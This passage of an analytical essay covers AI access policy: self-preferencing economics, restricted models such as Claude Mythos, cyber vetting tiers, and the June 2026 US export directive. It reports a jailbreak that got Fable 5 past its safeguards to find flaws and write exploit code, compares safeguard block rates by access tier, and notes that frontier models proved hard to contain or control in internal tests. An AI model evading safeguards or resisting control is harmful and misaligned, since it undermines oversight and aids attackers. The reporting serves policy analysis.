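- Δq* is the quality of service for the provider's own app minus the quality for rivals.
- γ measures how steeply the cost of better service rises.
- α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the model's service, as opposed to the developer's own work.
- m is the provider's profit margin on its own app.
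- s_U is the market share of the provider's app, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the price a rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market using the provider's model.
- η is the elasticity of entry, meaning the percentage change in ρ when service quality rises by 1%.
- q is the quality of service that rivals receive.

The first term inside the braces is the gain from favouring the provider's own app. Better service for that app attracts customers in proportion to s_U(1 − s_U), and worse service for a rival moves some of the rival's customers to the provider's app in proportion to s_U·s. Each customer gained brings in the margin m. The second term, pρη/q, is the access revenue the provider loses when poor service keeps rivals away.

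Take γ = 1, α = 0.5, m = 2, s_U = 0.4, s = 0.1, p = 0.2, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.5:

- gain from favouring the provider's app: 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.28
- lost access revenue: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.16
- quality gap: (0.28 − 0.16) / 1 = 0.12

If the access price rises to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the lost revenue is also 0.28 and the gap closes. The provider treats rivals better when it earns more from them. Besanson therefore expects almost no gap for Anthropic's consumer app, since about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and the API.

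This example shows how the formula responds to price, but it isn't a full solution, because the provider also chooses q. The provider's best choice of q must satisfy γq = pρη/q − α·m·s_U·s, which with these numbers gives q = 0.26 and no favouritism. Setting γ = 0.4 and p = 0.3 makes the example consistent. Rivals then get 0.5 and the provider's app gets 0.6, a gap of 0.1. An access price of 0.42 would close the gap if market shares and the probability of entry stayed the same.

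Besanson also considers how a provider may treat rivals equally while they are deciding which model to build on, then lower the quality of their service once switching has become expensive. The provider can lower quality only to the point where a rival would be equally well off leaving.

### How far to trust the model

Real customers have more choice than the model allows. Besanson cites estimates that Anthropic had 32% of business API use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, and some software can switch requests between providers. A rival that can leave easily has a high η, which reduces the gap. The model fits best where a product depends on features only one provider offers.

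The company ratings rest largely on judgement. Besanson reports an implied gap of 0.27 for Google, but the formula can't produce that number from the values listed. With α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 equal rivals, the gain from favouring Google's own products is at most about 0.08 before subtracting lost revenue, whatever Google's market share. Besanson presents the ratings as a comparison of risks, not as estimates, but even the comparison depends heavily on a score for how many products each company owns, and the formula doesn't include that score. I would trust the account of the incentives and ignore the ratings.

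The model also has no hard limit on capacity. The provider can always supply better service at a higher cost, so it never has to take chips from a rival to improve its own app, as it would with a fixed stock of chips. In the consistent example, taking one unit of service from a rival adds 0.04 to the profit of the provider's app. If the provider can give that unit to its own app, the gain rises to 0.28, before counting lost access revenue.

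A limit doesn't automatically widen the gap, though. Scarcity raises the value of each unit of service equally, whoever receives it, so the increase cancels out of the formula. Also, the worse a rival's service already is, the more revenue the provider loses by cutting it further. If scarcity adds 0.05 to the cost of each unit in the consistent example, everyone gets worse service and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03.

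This changes when demand exceeds capacity at the current price, because the provider can replace a rival that leaves with a customer from the waiting list and lose little or no revenue. The term pρη/q then falls towards zero, which removes the main restraint on favouritism. A provider in that position would rather sell to a bank than to a company with a competing coding tool. Raising the access price until the queue disappeared would restore the restraint, but at the expense of small customers.

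### Models that a provider withholds

A provider can also keep its best model from rivals altogether. Besanson measures this separately, in two ways. The capability gap, τ, is the withheld model's score minus the best available model's score, divided by the withheld model's score. If the two models score 80 and 60, τ is 0.25. The excluded share, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the withheld model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to about a dozen partners under Project Glasswing, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95.

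In the model, the provider gains more from withholding as either number rises, as long as the other is above zero. Rivals can't make up the difference with faster service or better software if the task needs the stronger AI model. But the proof leaves out the revenue a provider gives up by not selling its best product, and a competitor that releases an equally good AI model would end the advantage. Withholding can also benefit the public. Besanson adds a term for the damage wide release would cause and the fraction of it that restricted access prevents. If both are large, withholding is worthwhile even when it also helps the provider commercially.

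### Evidence of unequal service

Besanson reported that, as of April 2026, nobody had systematically measured whether providers give their own apps better service, and found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Even if it had moved capacity, that would not show an attempt to harm rivals, because a shortage can slow service for everyone.

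The evidence of unequal prices is clearer. After Anthropic blocked OpenClaw and similar tools, heavy users of those tools had to pay by the token, while the monthly fee still covered Claude Code. This gave Anthropic's own product an advantage that a speed test would not show.

Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's app and its API, at the same time of day and from the same region, for several months. A fair comparison would be difficult because the app may add hidden instructions, search the web or reuse stored results, and some of these are ordinary product features. The test would also have to compare customers who pay for the same service level, since otherwise the effects of Fast mode would look like favouritism.

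### A proposal for neutral access

Besanson's remedy, called Neutral Inference, would place four duties on providers that regulators designate:

- Give similarly placed API customers service about as good as the provider's own products receive.
- Keep records of how an assistant chooses between the provider's tools and other companies' tools.
- Offer fair terms that don't penalise competitors or customers who use several providers.
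- Explain why a model is restricted, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the conditions for wider release.

The first duty would allow Fast mode and reserved capacity, provided rivals could buy them on the same terms. It would also allow small differences, since strict equality could discourage investment, and would exempt measures against abuse. Regulators would designate a provider only if customers depended on its models, it competed with those customers, and switching was costly. There would also have to be either a measured quality gap above 0.1 or a poorly explained restriction with τ × κ above 0.2. Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all these conditions, but this is premature because nobody has measured the gap.

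The duty to include everyone with a comparable need would conflict most directly with safety. It would stop a provider from using security as an excuse to exclude a competitor, but with each additional organisation, more employees could misuse the model and thieves would have another place to steal access from. A regulator would have to judge whether the provider could monitor the newcomers as well as it monitored its first partners.

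## Claude Mythos and the vetting of security professionals

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and declined to sell it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to full control of a machine.

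Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the partners shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

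On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

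### Danger or a shortage of chips

Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. Sceptics suspected that the company lacked the chips to serve everyone, and in May *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that this accusation was growing louder. Some outside analysts doubted that the model was as dangerous as claimed, and Anthropic's services were having reliability problems.

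Both explanations fit what Anthropic did in April, because restricting a release saves capacity whatever the motive. At the Mythos Preview price, an agent's request with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 75 cents. The $100 million would pay for about 133 million such requests, or one for every seven or eight people who use ChatGPT each week.

Anthropic's decisions in June make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. The company released Fable 5 that month and kept Mythos 5 for approved organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Fable 5 as a way to make the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work, which helps attackers and defenders alike. A shortage of chips can't explain why that particular ability stayed restricted, because it gives a company reason to raise prices, cap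 use or make people wait, but no reason to treat a question about hacking differently from an equally long one about tax law.

Scarce compute may still explain part of the two-month wait for Fable. Anthropic could have released a version of Mythos in April that refused nearly all security work. It said its safeguards weren't ready and that it planned to try new ones on a less capable Opus model first. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, said Anthropic released Fable in June because it had become more confident in those safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). But Fable 5 also cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to serve a model of this class.

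The safeguards were also still crude in June. A week before launching Fable, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. It dealt with this by blocking far more than it needed to. Penn acknowledged that some legitimate security work would go to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

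Comparing dated test results for the safeguards with Anthropic's forecasts of spare capacity would show whether safety concerns or a shortage of chips caused the delay. If the April versions already stopped most attacks, the shortage was probably the cause. If attackers could easily get past them, the safety explanation holds for the whole period.

Commercial pressure may also have affected the timing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and points to economics. Commercial pressure is a reason to release a model sooner, so it counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerated the danger merely to keep customers waiting.

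### The Cyber Verification Program

Claude's public models block most security work, but programmers can still use them to review code and fix known problems. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program that had relaxed these blocks on Opus and Sonnet for vetted teams. The resulting Cyber Verification Program includes Mythos and has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
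| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

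Every tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. Applicants need a paid plan and must generally accept data retention.

How much the safeguards block depends heavily on the user's tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a test called CyScenarioBench. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt without approved access, 46 with Defense Access, and none with Red Team Access. In the Red Team tier, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. So for work of this kind, protection against a dishonest Red Team user comes almost entirely from the vetting and whatever monitoring follows.

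That vetting checks identity and professional standing. Individuals go through the ID check that some other Claude users also face, while organisations supply a legal name, address and registration number. A penetration-testing firm, which attacks clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, must also prove its expertise with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

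None of this proves that the target of a particular attack has consented. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so Anthropic relies heavily on their honesty. Teams that work for clients need separate approval for each service, and security firms can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model freely.

The security conditions guard against stolen accounts. Defense applicants need multi-factor authentication and must replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will bar long-lived keys from this tier and require phishing-resistant login. Red Team organisations must also run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

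The caps limit how many people could misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. They also make large employers ration seats among their staff. A consultancy with 300 testers can enrol only a quarter of them in Red Team Access, while a firm with 20 can enrol everyone. In a Claude Console organisation (one that uses the API), every administrator also takes a seat. If the organisation exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under the cap.

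Red Team reviews currently take more than two weeks because demand is high. Reviewers' time is therefore scarce too, and Anthropic rations it with a queue. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, but a penetration tester can do little with Defense Access if it blocks most offensive work. Faster reviews would shorten the queue but risk admitting more impostors.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

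### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, whose application form also leads into a programme called Daybreak. By June, OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations for access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which they could use to look for security flaws and study malware.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open more through Daybreak in stages, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Owen's *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier* (2026) quotes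 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "different tiers of cyber access".

Anthropic gives approved users its existing Claude models with looser safeguards, while OpenAI gives them a specialised model, which it introduced on November 5 and describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test. That training could keep an honest tester's agent out of someone else's network, but a dishonest user can set whatever limits he likes.

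To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs approval to join Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest cyber tier, and then further approval for the model itself. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists single sign-on and multi-factor authentication among the conditions for Daybreak Red, which are similar to the login rules for Anthropic's top tier. OpenAI also rations access by price, charging $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, 2.5 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

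### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. These figures draw on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check most of this, because partners often fix their own products without announcing it.

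They can check the open-source part, since Anthropic keeps a public ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined the November 2 version in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It claimed 37,966 findings in total but listed only 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave this breakdown for Infosecurity Magazine:

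| Status of the finding | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Fixes made up 0.57% of all findings, though Poireault puts the figure below 0.5%. This percentage is a poor measure of repair because the maintainers who look after open-source projects did not know about most of the findings. Of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, 4.3% were marked fixed.

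Anthropic's separate dashboard gives a better result, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws fixed, or 12%, according to a comparison in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). This larger count of fixes includes those by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. In May the dashboard showed 97 fixes among 1,596 reports, or 6%, according to a post on Openwall (2026). If the two dashboard counts used the same definition, the share fixed doubled in just over five months, while the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

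Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 made public, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts as real any duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The curl results suggest that this review removes many errors, though a single well-tested project may not be typical.

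Reviewers can't check the model's results as fast as it produces them. Anthropic now offers a free scanner that sends maintainers its results sooner but with less checking, so those who ask for it do more of the checking themselves. When it launched the scanner on October 8, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Most funding for open-source projects has come as computing credits. In August Anthropic created the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits for patching flaws, automating that work and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to write a patch but not for a volunteer to check it. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

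Garrity also questions how dangerous the flaws were. He traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That could mean the others were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time, so the low number is weak evidence about whether Glasswing worked.

### Who gets a head start

The main argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time before attackers have a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected other companies to reach Mythos's level within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release such models without safeguards. OpenAI declared Astra "Critical" less than five months after Glasswing began, although it restricted the model's cyber abilities too. The value of the head start depends on how fast people repair software. Large partners with their own engineers probably gained a good deal from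 it, and more than open-source projects with long queues of unfixed reports.

Small organisations had to rely on others for findings from Mythos. Large US banks with access to the model passed findings to community and regional banks without it, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic originally required partners to keep findings inside the programme, but by June it let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public under responsible-disclosure standards. It had admitted about 200 organisations, but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best cyber tools.

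Security products can reach many of them at less risk. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for business customers, has run on Mythos 5 since August. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is helping other security companies build similar services. This may be all a small hospital needs. Freelance penetration testers still can't get Red Team Access, because only organisations can apply.

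Access has also depended on nationality. Anthropic's named launch partners were all American, and before October only some verified US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026). Anthropic has offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). A European power company seeking Specialized Access must satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. Foreign users have reason to worry about that dependence, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were offline in June until the US government agreed to lift export controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

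Vetting also raises the question of who should judge what counts as legitimate work. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and reported that organisations had lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also sells its own security product, so some of the firms it vets may be competitors. One argument for letting providers decide is that they know their models well and can cut off a suspicious account within minutes, which a public agency would struggle to do.

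### Giving the decision to regulators

Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain would take much of this decision away from companies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body run access to AI systems in three tiers:

- AI for Learning has deliberately limited abilities, and anyone may use it anonymously or download it.
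- AI for Exploration serves research and development, with identity checks and records that become stricter as the system becomes more capable.
- Frontier AI is open only to vetted organisations and purposes, with full records of use and no public download.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

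T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A system with ratings of 3, 2, 2 and 1 therefore belongs in tier 3. The developer can't lower the tier by declaring that the system is for education.

Applied strictly, this rule seems too blunt for the case of Mythos. Fable 5 had frontier capability, so it would land in tier 3 and Anthropic could not have sold it to the public, even with its cyber abilities blocked. Toh and Jain also give a more flexible formula:

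B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

- X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads.
- K is the strength of control over use. It falls as access widens and rises with demonstrated safety.
- R is the expected harm, and R_max is the most harm the regulator will tolerate.
- B is the widest access that keeps harm within that limit.

Under this formula, good safeguards justify wider access, so a regulator could allow Fable and restrict Mythos. The formula fits the problem better than the tier rule does, but it requires an estimate of R, which nobody can yet make with much confidence for a new model.

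Public control would reduce the conflict of interest when a provider vets a competitor. It wouldn't necessarily shorten the queues, since a regulator needs expert reviewers too. The proposal also classifies systems in much more detail than it does users, and gives little help in deciding whether a particular penetration tester is honest. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates power, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway.

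### Models for staff only

A company can also keep a model for its own employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic promises members of its Cyber Verification Program new models as they arrive. If it keeps that promise during the pause, vetting could become the only way for outsiders to use its newest model.

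Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to go further and keep future frontier models internal. Many no longer believed the strongest existing models were safe to release. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

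Keeping a model internal greatly reduces its exposure to misuse, since an outsider would have to steal it or recruit an employee. The company could monitor every request, but it would be checking its own conduct, with no customers or outside researchers to notice problems. Defenders outside the company would lose access, like everyone else. The company could still use the model for research, but would give up revenue it needs to pay for its chips.

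Anthropic responded to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is true of a model that is hard to contain, because employees may connect it to valuable code and computing systems. Amodei's announcement includes one limit on the company's own use, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

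## June 2026: the US government decides which customers get new models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided which customers could use their restricted models. That month the US government took over part of that decision. President Trump signed an order for voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline, and officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a short list of customers.

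| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
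| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

The public lost Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for Sol. Mythos 5 has stayed limited to approved organisations.

### The voluntary order of June 2

Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the signed order allows 30.

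The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
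4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage can last, so a developer could follow the process exactly and still keep the public waiting for months.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed licensing this way, because he invoked no statute that would allow it. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it did not exist when the government acted against Anthropic ten days after the order.

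### The binding directive of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

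Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or to transfer them to a foreign national in the United States, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. An export control expert said the department had never used this power before, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

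Other experts doubted that the law applied. Customers send requests to Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the model, and export regulations do not control that kind of remote access. Anthropic objected to the directive but obeyed it.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An IP address suggests where a user is, but a French engineer in Boston has the same kind of address as her American colleague. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls for checking nationality.

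### How strong the security case was

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

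Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already present. He called the government's action "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if it wanted to beat China, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the ban.

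Anthropic stood to gain from this result, and Stamos is an executive at an AI security company. But the other models were public, so the comparison is easy to repeat, and it strongly supports the claim that this bypass gave attackers nothing new.

It is weaker evidence that Fable posed no added danger. Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and a small gap in them could be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Amodei of alarming Washington by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning about its abilities.

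That argument could justify a short pause while engineers examined the gap, but not a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could use the same bypass. The government also had an earlier chance to raise its concerns. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials helped test Fable 5 before launch and approved its deployment.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

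- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone can find out about it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Even with a score, officials could still disagree about how much a minor failure reveals about the chance of a major one.

### The request to OpenAI

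OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch. Officials asked for a limited release, and on June 26 the company opened the model only to what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI cited no directive or threatened penalty. But the request came within weeks of the order that had shut down its main rival's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

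OpenAI rated Sol's cyber ability below its "Critical" level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI agreed to the limited release as the quickest route to a wide one, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners.

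A small preview also saves computing capacity, as the restriction on Mythos did in April. But a chip shortage probably doesn't explain the limited preview of Sol, because OpenAI opened the model to everyone less than two weeks later. In the same announcement, OpenAI separately said that only selected customers would get a very fast version of Sol, which runs on Cerebras chips, while it expanded capacity.

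Not every developer had joined the voluntary process. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that on June 24 the White House was still urging Meta to sign an agreement to submit its models. A company could therefore stay out of the process, at least for a time, though Meta's position is little evidence of what would have happened if it had tried to release a model like Mythos.

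### Who chose the approved customers

Lutnick decided which customers got Mythos 5. His letter of June 26 removed the licence requirement for institutions on an attached list, Annex A, and for their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. The list held more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time and bring back licensing, as The State of AI reported.

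OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). The Associated Press reported that about 20 customers had approval at first and that OpenAI did not name them (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

The government published no criteria for either list. Lutnick wrote of "appropriate safeguards" and "trusted partners", but according to GovConWire, the Commerce Department did not explain how it had picked the Mythos institutions. One known concern was that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners that officials thought were too closely linked to China, Semafor reported. These reportedly included a South Korean telecoms company.

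Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were deciding who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her claim that there was no law is too strong for Anthropic's case, because Lutnick cited a statute, but it describes OpenAI's case well.

Published criteria are especially important here because the government had other dealings with both companies. It had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Altman confirmed in July that talks about a possible government stake in OpenAI were continuing, according to Quartz (2026). A government with such a stake would gain financially from delaying OpenAI's competitors. The June decisions do not prove favouritism, since each company waited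 about two weeks for relief, but outsiders had no criteria to check the decisions against.

### The terms of wider release

Anthropic got Fable 5 back after it trained a new safety classifier with the government's involvement. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside significant computing capacity for government testing and research. Keeping the government's confidence therefore used some compute that might have served customers.

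The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

### Fewer attackers, but fewer defenders and testers

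During these weeks, customers could not get access by paying more. Sol's list price was $5 per million input tokens, half of Fable's, and $30 per million output tokens, but a bank outside the approved group could not buy it. Foreign customers who had paid for Fable lost access along with everyone else, however little they used it.

The closure reduced the number of people who could misuse the models. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access on the evening of June 12. Official lists also make monitoring easier, because a provider can look closely at 20 organisations. How much danger the closure removed depends on what attackers could still do with other models, and other models had the same abilities that Amazon's report described.

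Defenders lost more, because Glasswing's foreign members and some of its American ones still had to wait for Mythos 5 after June 26. The executives complained in their open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Trump had ordered officials on June 2 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, but a list of about 20 companies could do little for them directly.

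The closure also cut off people who might have found more gaps in Fable's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, but the directive barred its British staff from using the model. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access just as the company was trying to fix the problem. When Fable returned, Anthropic started a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks, which they can find only if they have access to the model.

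### Where the excluded users could go

Anthropic's June statements contain no figures on where Fable's users went. Many probably returned to their previous models, since Fable had been available for only three days and Opus 4.8 still worked. Glasswing partners could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview, which the directive did not mention.

Others could have switched to GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Switching to Kimi would have put their requests outside both Anthropic's monitoring and Lutnick's control. Weekly token counts from OpenRouter could show how common this was, if they separated existing customers from new ones. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

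### The review process since June

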